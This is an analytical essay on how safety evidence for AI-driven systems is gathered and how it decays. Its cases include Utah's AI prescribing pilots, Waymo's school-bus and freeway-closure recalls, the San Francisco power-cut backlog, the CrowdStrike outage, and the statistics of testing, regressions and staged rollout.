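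If 500 patients pass through the first two stages without a serious error, the 3/*p* rule shows with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below 0.6%. A harm that affects 1 patient in 5,000 would have a 90% chance of not appearing among them. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the company's medical adviser said it had also tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. That many cases without a serious error could lower the limit to 0.03%, provided the cases resembled those of the app's real patients and reviewers could recognise every error.

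Automation bias could make the agreement figure misleading. Suppose the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, and physicians who see its recommendations approve all of the correct ones and 60% of the wrong ones. They would agree with the AI 96% of the time, enough to pass the 95% target, although it was right only 90% of the time. A second physician helps less if both see the same recommendation. The state could reduce this bias by having physicians choose a treatment before they see the AI's choice.

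Reviews after the fact can't prevent the first harm, and reviewing only a sample finds rare errors slowly. If the system wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month and one of them was wrong, a random 10% sample would include a wrong one about once every ten months, or about once during the one-year pilot.

Most of the protection comes from limits on what the system can prescribe. It can choose only from preapproved treatments applied to the skin. It can't prescribe isotretinoin, an oral acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, so no physician has to catch a mistaken prescription for it. Fixed rules also block or refer minors, pregnant or breastfeeding patients, and people with severe acne. These rules depend on accurate information, so a patient who doesn't know she is pregnant could pass the check.

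Utah's earlier pilot, in which Doctronic's AI system renews existing prescriptions, relies more heavily on supervision because it covers many more drugs. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that 11 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for a halt in March 2026, citing side effects and drug interactions. The Utah Department of Commerce pointed out in its reply, *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), that a physician was still reviewing every refill. That answers the concern only until the pilot's next phase, when the system can send refills straight to a pharmacist.

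Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company's physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended in the first five months. They rejected the rest, though not all of those would have been dangerous.

Originally, the pilot could move to the next phase after 250 prescriptions in total. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports 192 drugs, which would mean an average of 1.3 prescriptions per drug. The state has since changed this to 250 for each group of medications and removed two drugs from the list. Even 250 prescriptions without an error would only show that a group's error rate is below 1.2%.

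### Who is responsible?

People normally hold someone responsible for a harm if that person could have foreseen and prevented it. A responsibility gap arises when a machine causes harm and nobody clearly meets both conditions. Suppose a car automatically brakes for a pedestrian who isn't there, and a lorry hits it from behind. The car's driver had no time to prevent the braking, and the engineers may have met every limit on false alarms.

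Utah addresses liability by requiring a licensed physician to be the prescriber of record. Companies must carry insurance or self-insure, and patients keep their right to sue for malpractice, so an injured patient has someone to claim against. But in the third stage, the physician named on a prescription may never have seen it. It would be fairer to hold that physician responsible for approving the treatment rules and doing the reviews properly than for each decision.

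Responsibility is harder to assign when the supervisor had enough time but followed bad advice. Assaad and Williams (2026), in *Technology and tactics*, note that when AI advises leaders on whether to use military force, its subtle influence on their decisions is hard to trace. A radiologist who accepts a wrong suggestion has the authority to reject it, but if most radiologists would make the same mistake, blaming one will do little to prevent it from happening again.

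Naming a responsible supervisor also does not by itself reduce the error rate, and it may make a manufacturer less careful. Responsibility should therefore fall mainly on those who could have reduced the risk. For ghost braking, that is the company that set the false-alarm limit and sold the car. Unclear responsibility can also discourage people from using good systems. *Beyond Human Error*, from the CRUSER research programme at the US Naval Postgraduate School, warns that commanders will avoid even advanced systems they do not trust if they remain responsible for what those systems do.

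### When supervision works

Human supervision is much more promising when supervisors have enough time and their own source of information. The hydrogen-fuelling design gives operators both, and its automatic shutdown protects the plant if they do nothing.

A radiologist can also look at a scan again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists sometimes changed a rating because the AI had drawn their attention to something they had missed, and sometimes only because they trusted the AI more than themselves.

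Asking people for their own judgement first may help. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching and trust in radiography*, participants interpreted X-rays before and after seeing the AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points for students). These losses look small compared with the mammogram results, perhaps because participants had already committed to an answer, but the two experiments used different tasks and measures.

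A safety case that relies on a supervisor needs evidence about how the person and the machine work together. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Habli, Preston and Sujan, 2025) reviews 22 demonstrator projects and argues that safety assurance often focuses too narrowly on technical performance. One way to get this evidence is to plant known errors in a simulator and count how many the supervisor corrects. If supervisors correct all 30 planted errors, engineers can be 95% confident that they miss no more than about 10% of errors like those. Engineers should spread the errors over many uneventful shifts, because supervisors who meet several in an hour will be more alert than they would be at work.

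## What happens to safety evidence when the system keeps changing?

Planting errors in a simulator can show how well supervisors catch the mistakes of one version of a machine. After an update, the machine may make different mistakes, and the supervisors may miss them. The rest of a safety case has the same problem, because a test, a proof or a driving record describes the system as it was at the time, and manufacturers now send new software to cars and medical devices already in use. Burton and McDermid add that the surroundings and society's expectations about risk change too, so a product's safety argument can stop being valid even if the product is never updated.

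### What one release can change

An update to a braking system like SMIRK could change four things, and each affects different evidence.

| What changes | Example | Evidence that engineers must renew |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | They add images of people on scooters | The claim that the data are complete and correctly labelled, and all tests of the retrained model |
| Model parameters | They retrain on the same images | Miss and false-alarm rates, the filter for unfamiliar images, and tests of the whole car |
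| Surrounding software | The car brakes at five seconds to collision instead of four | The ghost-braking analysis and tests of the whole car |
| Design domain | The car may now drive at night | The hazard analysis, the data requirements, and nearly all test results |

Retraining a detector on the same images can change which people it misses, even if its average accuracy stays the same, because training usually starts from random parameter values and takes the images in random order.

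Some evidence remains valid after a change. If engineers change only the braking threshold, the detector still misses the same share of pedestrians in each image. However, the car now acts on people further away, where the detector may be less accurate, so the old tests of the whole car no longer apply.

### How fixing one fault can cause another

All of a neural network's outputs depend on the same parameters, so a change that corrects one output can make another wrong. Suppose a vehicle has a very simple detector that gives each object a score of 3*u* − *w*, where *u* measures how upright the object looks and *w* measures how prominent its wheels are. A positive score means "pedestrian". The vehicle brakes for shopping trolleys, so engineers retrain the detector, and the new score is 3*u* − 1.6*w*.

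| Object | *u* | *w* | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person on foot | 0.9 | 0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Shopping trolley | 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Wheelchair user | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.1 |

The new detector ignores trolleys, but it also ignores people in wheelchairs. A weight of 1.25 on the wheels would have handled all three objects correctly, but training would not reliably reach that weight unless the images included enough wheelchair users.

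An update can make a system fail on cases it used to handle. Engineers call this a regression, and average scores can hide it. Suppose an old detector misses 400 of 10,000 test pedestrians and a new one misses 300. The new detector might find 250 of the pedestrians the old one missed but miss 150 that the old one found. Half of its misses would then be new, and safeguards built around the old misses may not cover them. Engineers can find these cases by running both versions on the same images and examining every result that differs.

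### How much evidence one release can collect

In October 2025 Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). (NHTSA is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator.) At that pace, the 3/*p* rule for failure-free testing gives these times for a single release:

| Claim about one release, at 95% confidence | Failure-free miles | Time needed |
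|---|---|---|
| Fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers | 14 million | 7 weeks |
| No more fatal crashes than human drivers | 300 million | Almost 3 years |
| A tenth as many fatal crashes | 3 billion | 29 years |

Waymo has since roughly doubled its mileage, which would halve the time needed to test each claim. But most of its fleet received one release in mid-September 2025 and the next about eight weeks later, in November. Eight weeks is long enough to test the first claim but far too short to test the other two.

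A company can collect more miles by combining those from several releases. But the rule holds only for an unchanged system, so the company must then argue that each new version is no worse than the last.

Doubts about that argument accumulate. Suppose engineers are 95% sure that the old version meets a safety limit, and 99% sure that the new one is no worse. The two doubts together come to at most 6%, so they can be at least 94% sure that the new version meets the limit. After ten such updates with no fresh evidence, that minimum falls to 85%, or to 45% if they are only 95% sure about each update.

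Engineers can support the argument by replaying recorded situations. If a new version handles 1,000 recorded encounters with stopped school buses without a new mistake, they can be 95% confident that it makes new mistakes in at most 0.3% of similar encounters. Replaying covers only the situations they have thought to record, so it can't show that the new version is no worse in others.

In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman objects to pooling Waymo's miles across software versions. Most of the 100 million miles the company was citing came from other versions, so he doubts that they predict the safety of the current one. He is right about any single version, but a long record is also evidence about how well the company checks its releases. If 30 releases had included one serious regression, a reasonable estimate of the chance of one in the next release would be about 6% (adding one to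 the regressions and two to the releases, as BMW's engineers did with their sensor tests). That estimate is useful, but much less reassuring than the 100-million-mile total.

### Waymo and the school buses

When an American school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, other traffic must stop because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving past such buses.

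| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the release that introduced the fault. Most of the fleet receives it in mid-September |
| 22 September | First known event |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to send out a fix ahead of its normal schedule |
| 5–17 November | The fix reaches all affected cars in stages |
| 24 November | NHTSA asks Waymo about 19 incidents in Austin |
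| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car passes another bus in Austin |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix was adequate |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The software already had features to keep cars out of the way of "priority vehicles", which include school buses. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and the car drove on. The older features had not caused this behaviour before, so the fault came from the combination of old and new software.

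An incident in Atlanta on 22 September shows how dangerous this could be. According to NHTSA, a driverless car came out of a side street towards the right side of a stopped bus. The car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side.

Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while investigating a rise in such events. The company knew of 12 related traffic citations between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions. It also noted that the cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing a bus. That reduces the danger, but it leaves the cars relying on detection alone, and the rule about buses exists to protect children whom a driver sees too late.

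A gradual release might not have exposed the fault. Waymo's cars received twelve citations in seven weeks while driving two million miles a week, or roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. If Waymo had first put the August release on 5% of its cars for four weeks, those cars would have driven about 400,000 miles, with around a 70% chance of no citation. Waymo could have improved its chance of finding the fault by checking every encounter with a stopped bus instead of waiting for citations.

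### After the fix

The Austin school district recorded violations with cameras on its buses. Its lawyer wrote that five of the first 19 came after Waymo's letter of 5 November describing its software updates (Transport Topics, *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*). Some of those cars may not yet have had the fix, which took until 17 November to reach the whole fleet. But district officials pointed to at least three incidents after that date (The Washington Times, 2025), and by mid-January the district's count of violations had reached 24 (School Transportation News).

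The violation on 12 January had a different cause. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

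The November fix stopped the software from prioritizing "don't block the bus" over "stay stopped", but that would not help when a person gives the wrong answer. Koopman argues that Waymo's explanation was incomplete from the start, because in many of the videos the cars never visibly stopped or slowed. If so, the company could have repaired the fault it described and passed every test for it while other causes of the same hazard remained. A test for the hazard itself would check that the car stays stopped until the signals are off, whatever might cause it to move.

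Koopman also counts the December recall as a second failed fix, but NHTSA's file shows that the recall installed nothing new. Its remedy was the update that every car had already received by 17 November. Waymo's safety board decided on the recall on 2 December, eight days after the head of NHTSA's defects office asked in an email whether the company planned one (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

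*Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) reports Waymo's view that recall procedures are poorly suited to continuous software updates. The company has a point, since this recall required no action from owners. But the recall also put a dated account of the fault on the public record. Without it, outsiders would have had little chance of learning that an update had caused the problem.

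### What the recall query shows

NHTSA opened its query because most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. A query is a request for information and can lead to a new recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed.

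The total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Austin's published figures can't account for NHTSA's finding that most incidents came after the software fix. At least 14 of the district's 24 violations came on or before 5 November, so at most ten came after the fix. NHTSA must therefore have counted incidents in other places or later in 2026.

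The fix may have helped even if the cars passed school buses more times after it than before, because the period after it was much longer. Suppose there were 40 incidents in the nine weeks before the fix was complete, and 60 in the next 30 school weeks. The fix would not have ended the incidents, but the rate would have fallen from more than four a week to two while the number of cars and miles was growing.

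Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. Austin alone recorded more than one violation a week in the autumn term, and April to early November contains about 20 school weeks, so going that long without a citation would be very unlikely if nothing had improved. But a citation requires a camera or a police officer, so the lack of citations is weak evidence of improvement in districts whose buses have no cameras.

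Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that in December 2025 Waymo also said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. Koopman thinks they were worse. He compares 24 violations by about 200 Waymo cars in Austin, or 12%, with a rate of roughly 1% for human drivers. But NHTSA's figures suggest that each Waymo car drove about 1,000 miles a week, around four times as far as a typical private car, so its violation rate per mile would have been about three times the human rate rather than twelve. The best comparison would be violations per encounter with a stopped bus, which Waymo could calculate from its own data.

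Koopman also cites a figure from the district's police that about 98% of ticketed drivers did not get a second ticket that term, which he takes as a sign that people learn and the robotaxis don't. But if only about 1% of drivers get a ticket in a term, about 99% of ticketed drivers would avoid a second even if tickets changed nobody's behaviour.

### Keeping the cars on the road during a repair

Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and declined, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. Koopman argues that the company should have excluded stopped school buses from its design domain until it could show that it had solved the problem. Its cars could have avoided known bus stops at the scheduled times,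 or treated every stopped school bus as if children were getting off.

This is the strongest criticism of Waymo's response, because it doesn't depend on how good the fix was. Such limits would have cost the company some business for a few hours a day. When its cars had trouble with freeway construction zones in 2026, Waymo did restrict freeway driving while it worked on a remedy, according to NHTSA.

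Limits of this kind also take pressure off the engineers. If cars keep driving with a dangerous fault until the next release, every day of testing prolongs the danger, which gives the team a reason to test less. When the cars avoid the situation where the fault is dangerous, the team can test for as long as it needs.

Commercial deadlines push in the same direction. *Unsafe at any AUC* lists permanent rush work among the conditions that precede disasters, and notes that organisations often see safety work as adding cost, delaying projects and slowing functional improvements. The effect grows as updates become more frequent. If a full safety evaluation takes six weeks, a company that releases software every four weeks has to run evaluations in parallel or leave parts out. Waymo's recall report does not describe how the company tested the August release, so readers cannot judge from it whether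 haste contributed to the fault.

### The case for quick repair

Slow updates can also harm people. Suppose a fault causes one dangerous failure per million miles in a fleet that drives two million miles a week. If the company fixes the fault in three weeks, the fleet will have about six dangerous failures in that time. If the fix waits half a year for a full review, the fleet will have about 52.

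A quick repair can introduce a new fault, but this matters less than one might expect. Let *r* be the probability that a repair introduces a new fault, and *k* how often that fault causes failures compared with the old one. If each new fault also takes three weeks to repair, the expected total number of failures is:

6 × (1 + *rk* + (*rk*)² + …) = 6 / (1 − *rk*)

With a 20% chance of introducing an equally frequent fault, the total is 7.5, still far below 52. If the new faults are three times as frequent, it is 15. If they are five times as frequent, *rk* reaches 1 and the total grows without limit, because each repair adds as much risk as it removes. Quick repair is therefore worthwhile as long as repairs remove clearly more risk than they add. The calculation treats all failures as equally severe, so a company that fixes a nuisance such as needless braking should be more cautious than one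 that fixes a fault that could kill someone.

Peter Bishop's statistical model, cited by Bloomfield and Rushby, estimates how many failures and accidents to expect over a system's whole life if engineers correct faults as they appear. Under this model, a system can be acceptably safe over its lifetime even if nobody could show at the start that its failure rate was extremely low.

An older argument by Bishop and Bloomfield shows how long this can take. A fault that causes failures at a rate λ per mile has a probability of e^(−λ*n*) of staying hidden for *n* miles. Its expected contribution to the failure rate after *n* miles is therefore λe^(−λ*n*). This is largest when λ = 1/*n*, because more frequent faults have probably appeared already and rarer ones do little harm. If the software started with *N* faults, and engineers notice every failure and repair each fault perfectly, the expected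 failure rate after *n* miles is at most:

*N* / (e × *n*)

If a system starts with 100 faults that could each cause a fatal crash, the worst-case limit after 271 million miles, the distance Waymo's cars have driven, would be about 136 fatal crashes per billion miles. Lowering that limit to 10 per billion, about the American average, would take 3.7 billion miles of driving. The true rate could be much lower, but *The Fly-Fix-Fly Antipattern for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) similarly concludes that a company that relies only on repairing faults as they appear would need an infeasible amount of driving. It also objects to assuming, without evidence, that repairs introduce no new faults. Waymo's August release supports that objection, since an ordinary improvement introduced a new fault.

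Companies can limit the harm with bootstrapping, the staged expansion that Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini analyse in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (2022). After an update to the driving software, a company may have to return to an earlier step. A cautious company would limit the new version to fewer cars again until that version has its own record of safe operation.

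### How medicine, aviation and the car industry control updates

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers get approval for some changes in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will retrain and test the model each time, and what risks the changes bring. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and later changes that follow the plan need no new application.

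For example, a plan for software that finds collapsed lungs on X-rays might allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided the software still finds 95% of cases in a fixed test set. The plan would not cover detecting a second disease. Such a plan makes regressions less likely because the manufacturer has to set the pass mark before it sees the results.

Reusing one test set for successive models raises the chance that an inadequate one passes by luck. Suppose a model that is slightly too inaccurate has a 5% chance of passing. If developers train 20 such models and submit any that passes, the chance that at least one passes is 64%, assuming the results are independent. The test plan should limit the number of attempts or require fresh test data.

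Recalls suggest that the first approval is often a weaker point than later changes. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found that 60 of 950 FDA-authorised devices, about 6%, had been involved in 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common reason was an error in diagnosis or measurement. These numbers cover faults in any part of a device, so they do not show how often the learned component, or an update to it, caused the recall.

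Aviation is stricter about model changes. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that developers train and freeze before approval, and excludes models that keep learning in flight. The industry standard ARP6983/ED-324 starts from the same position. Freezing means that the model in the aircraft is exactly the one engineers tested, so all its flight hours are evidence about the same version. But a known weakness stays in service until the manufacturer gets a new version approved. Airlines can often work around it, for instance by telling pilots not to use the function in certain weather. A robotaxi has no driver to instruct, so its operator has to build such limits into the software.

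Carmakers have more freedom. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, describes safety work as a cycle in which engineers monitor the system in use, collect new data, retrain the system and revise the safety argument. In countries that apply UN Regulation No. 156, a carmaker needs an approved system for managing software updates and must check whether each update affects the vehicle's approval. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA usually steps in only after a problem appears.

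The American approach let Waymo repair its whole fleet within three weeks of deciding to, but it also let the August release reach most of the fleet without any outside check for regressions. A change control plan for robotaxis could keep most of that speed. A company might agree in advance that every release must pass a fixed set of tests involving school buses, emergency vehicles and construction zones, and that its cars will avoid any situation in which a new version does worse than the old one.

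## Why does a rare fault matter more in a large fleet?

A release can pass every test and still contain a fault too rare for the tests to trigger. How often that fault causes trouble depends on how much people use the software. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake once every 10 million miles. At 15,000 miles a year, a single car would make it about once every 670 years, so its owner would almost certainly never see it. A fleet that drives 5 million miles a week would make the same mistake about every two weeks.

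The expected number of failures is the rate per mile multiplied by the miles driven, so it grows with the fleet even if the software gets no worse.

| Miles per week | One failure per 10 million miles | One failure per 50 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | One every 2 years | One every 10 years |
| 5 million | One every 2 weeks | One every 10 weeks |
| 50 million | 5 a week | 1 a week |

If the fleet grows from 5 million to 50 million miles a week while engineers make the fault five times rarer per mile, failures still double, from one every two weeks to one a week.

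If robotaxi trips replace human driving, a larger fleet means more robotaxi crashes but fewer crashes overall. At the rates in Waymo's published comparison, robotaxis would have about 3 crashes with an injury over 5 million miles, compared with 19 for human drivers. If passengers would otherwise have taken a train, the robotaxi crashes are mostly additional.

The accident rate per mile is therefore still the right way to compare a robotaxi with a human driver when accidents happen one at a time, but it is less useful when many cars fail together.

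### Copies that repeat one mistake

A common-cause failure occurs when several components or copies fail for the same reason. Engineers already worry about this within a single vehicle, where two sensors may miss the same pedestrian. In a fleet, the copies are whole cars running the same software.

Suppose 200 cars pass each of 100 roadworks, and the average chance of driving into the closed lane is 1%. If the drivers are human and their errors are independent, about two cars enter the closed lane at each site, and almost never more than ten. If the cars share one model that misreads the layout at one site in 100, all 200 cars enter the closed lane at that site and none do at the other 99. The average is two cars per site in both cases, but a road crew can deal with two cars much more easily than with 200.

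Real fleets and drivers fall between these extremes. A badly placed sign misleads many people, and five human drivers also passed the Austin school bus that a Waymo car passed in January 2026. Two copies of a model may act differently because one is in another lane or has a lorry blocking its view. But copies differ only in what their sensors pick up, whereas human drivers also differ in experience, eyesight and caution.

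Common causes also weaken the evidence from a large fleet. If 50 cars pass the same roadworks correctly in one night, engineers learn little more about the model than from the first few.

### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

In 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into freeway lanes closed for construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the spring events, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the autumn counts.

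| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Cars in Phoenix drive past ramp closure signs into construction zones, once on the first date and five times on the second |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes |
| 16–29 June | A software update reaches every driverless car |
| 1 October–6 November | Eight more entries into closed lanes |
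| 9 November | Three more entries |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles |

The events are clustered, as one would expect from copies of the same software. The 13 spring events in the table fell on only three days. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three cars entered one closure on Route 101 on 5 November. NHTSA's file attributes the May entries to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The file does not give the number of Waymo cars that passed the same closures correctly, so it cannot be used to calculate how consistently the copies repeated the error.

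The entries were rare for any single car. Waymo's cars were driving about 50 million miles a quarter in mid-2026. At that pace, eight entries in 37 days would be about one per 2.5 million miles, or one every 170 years for a car driving 15,000 miles a year. The rate per freeway mile was higher, because much of Waymo's driving is on city streets.

Waymo recorded no collisions or injuries in the 11 autumn entries. Even if the entries were independent, 11 without a collision would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 24% of such entries lead to one. Cars that enter the same closure together are not independent, so the evidence is weaker than that. The other November recall concerned officers directing traffic by hand and followed a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo car was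 following an officer's directions when something briefly obstructed the officer.

Waymo called the freeway episodes "largely isolated incidents", but California's Department of Motor Vehicles saw a pattern that had continued despite earlier corrections, and judged the freeway service an imminent hazard to public safety. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo had updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, three days before the last three entries.

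All of Waymo's cars use the same driving system, so California restricted all of them, whereas a state can suspend one reckless person's licence and leave other drivers on the road. Waymo then paused its freeway rides in every other market. At the end of November it still had no permanent remedy for the closed-lane fault.

### The San Francisco power cut

Some failures can happen only in a fleet. On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

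SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times, and that stopped cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. The authority also counts more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. This is probably a count of stops, since one car can stop several times and *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or more.

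The surge also slowed Waymo's hotline for emergency services when the city most needed cars moved. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and once waited 53 minutes on hold.

A queue for remote help can fail this suddenly. Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote workers it has per car, so these figures are invented. Suppose 1,000 cars share 15 remote workers, and each request takes one minute to answer. On a normal day each car asks for help every two hours, so the workers get about eight requests a minute. They can answer 15, so cars rarely wait. During a power cut each moving car asks every 25 minutes, which would make 40 requests a minute if all the cars were moving. The backlog grows until only 375 cars are moving, because they send just the 15 requests a minute that the workers can answer.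 The other 625 are stuck waiting for about 40 minutes each. Doubling the staff would still leave 250 cars waiting for about eight minutes each.

Testing a single car would not reveal this problem, because one car at a dark signal gets an immediate answer to its confirmation request. Waymo introduced these requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and says they worked during smaller outages. It kept the same safeguard as more cars came to rely on it.

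Waymo eventually suspended the service and told its cars to pull over. It can now tell the whole fleet about a regional outage, so that cars at dark signals need not ask for help. This should prevent the same backlog, but it also removes a human check from many crossings on the same day. If the cars misjudge a certain type of dark junction, they may now all make that mistake without a person checking first.

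### One faulty update on millions of computers

A clear example of one update failing everywhere at once involved ordinary software. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a new configuration file to Windows computers running its Falcon program. The file made the program look for a 21st input value when it had only 20, so the program read past the end of the list and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, Microsoft estimated, 8.5 million computers had crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments and operations. Withdrawing the file did not fix computers that kept crashing on restart, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

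CrowdStrike found that the mismatch had been in the program for months. Earlier files had never made real use of the 21st value, so the fault stayed hidden until the new file did. Almost every computer that loaded that file failed in the same way, whether it belonged to an airline, a bank or a hospital.

Microsoft had a similar experience in November 2026, when an outage disrupted its email and office services for about 24 hours. *Microsoft Says Services Fully Restored After Outage Roiled World* (Day, Anderson and Constantz, 2026) reports complaints from more than 70 countries and effects on police departments and hospitals. Britain's National Health Service rescheduled some procedures. Microsoft said that AI agents had no part in the outage.

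Both outages show that otherwise unrelated organisations can fail together because they share a supplier. This could also happen to robotaxi companies that buy the same driving model, or to hospitals that use the same model to read scans. For learned components in safety-critical systems, though, this is still an argument by analogy.

Even a small dependence between fleets can make them fail together far more often, as with two detectors that share a cause of misses. Suppose three companies run robotaxis in a city, and each fleet breaks down on one day in 1,000. If a tenth of those breakdowns come from faults at a supplier all three share, the fleets all stop together about once in 10,000 days, rather than once in a billion days if their breakdowns were independent. A city that counts on one company's cars to replace another's should ask what the companies have in common. Using different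 suppliers helps, but perhaps less than expected, since Gottschalk and colleagues found that networks trained on separate data still made many of the same errors.

### AI systems that react to one another

Machines can also disrupt one another without sharing a fault, as trading programs did on 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. US regulators found that a large automated sale had set off rapid trading among other programs, which at one point passed more than 27,000 futures contracts back and forth in 14 seconds. The episode shows how quickly automated systems can amplify one another's actions, although it did not depend on learned components and trading is not safety-critical in the sense used here.

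Cases observed on the road are much smaller. A video accompanying Wang's report shows three Waymo cars blocking a residential street. Two appear to have hit each other, and the third seems to have stopped when it sensed them.

Most of the larger risks have been identified through hypothetical scenarios. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) constructs one in which AI agents trade power on an electricity grid. The agents may follow one another and make prices volatile, or keep prices high without explicitly agreeing to do so. The study does not estimate how likely these harms are.

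The size of a fleet can determine whether a small error dies out or grows. Suppose home batteries charge when electricity is cheap and stop when it is expensive, and all of them react to the last published price. If the price is 1 cent too low, 10,000 batteries start charging and push the next price 0.5 cents too high. They then cut back, which leaves the price 0.25 cents too low, and the disturbance dies out. With 30,000 batteries running the same software, the combined reaction is three times as strong, so the errors are 1, 1.5, 2.25 and 3.4 cents and keep growing. Engineers could calm the larger system by making each battery react less strongly or by spreading the reactions over time, but they would have to study the batteries together to discover the problem.

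This model leaves out the limits and operators of a real grid. It shows only that testing one battery, or even 10,000, may not reveal how 30,000 will behave.

### Faster discovery and shared repair

A large fleet also helps engineers find and remove faults. A company whose cars drive 100,000 miles a week would wait about two years on average to see a fault that appears once in 10 million miles. If its cars drove 5 million miles a week, the wait would be about two weeks.

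A single repair can be sent to every car that shares the fault. Waymo's June update reached all 3,871 affected cars in two weeks, whereas human drivers who misread cones would each have to learn separately.

Separate rare faults in many small fleets can cause far more failures in total than one such fault in a large fleet. Suppose 50 small companies each drive 100,000 miles a week. Each has its own fault that causes a failure once every 10 million miles, and each takes three weeks to repair it after the first failure. Together they will have about 52 failures before all the faults are fixed. One large company that drives the same total distance with one such fault, and takes as long to repair it, will have two or three.

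This advantage depends on engineers noticing the first failure and repairing its cause. In the school-bus case, a month passed between the faulty release and the first known event. The advantage also shrinks when the first occurrence involves many cars, as on 18 May, because engineers have no single early failure to learn from. Cars still entered closed lanes after the June repair, although the autumn entries may have had a different cause.

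### Staged rollout

A company can limit the danger and keep much of the benefit of scale by installing an update on a small share of its cars first, checking for problems, and then expanding. Suppose a fleet that drives 5 million miles a week runs an update on 1% of its cars for a week and then on 10% for another week. The table gives the chance that a new fault appears at least once.

| The fault appears once every | During the 1% stage | By the end of the 10% stage |
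|---|---|---|
| 10,000 miles | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 100,000 miles | 39% | Almost 100% |
| 1 million miles | 5% | 42% |
| 10 million miles | 0.5% | 5% |

Staging works very well against frequent faults. CrowdStrike's file crashed computers almost as soon as they loaded it, so a trial on a tiny share of customers would have exposed the problem. The company released new versions of its program in stages, but it sent this type of configuration file to everyone at once. It has since begun to stage those files too. Carmakers should also stage changes to maps, settings and remote workers' instructions, because any of these can change how a whole fleet behaves.

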